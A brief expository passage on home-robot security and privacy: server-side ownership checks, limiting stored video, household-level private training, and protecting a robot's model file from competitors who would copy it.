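Checking ownership of a home robot on the server doesn't affect the robot's control system, and DJI and Shark both made their repairs without any action from owners. The manufacturer should then reduce how much video it collects and keeps, because every recording on its server is exposed if the ownership check fails. Private training, with the household as the unit of privacy, is relevant only to the recordings that remain.

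A competitor who buys a home robot to copy its model poses a different threat. To counter it, the manufacturer should protect the model file before spending money on shielding the chip.
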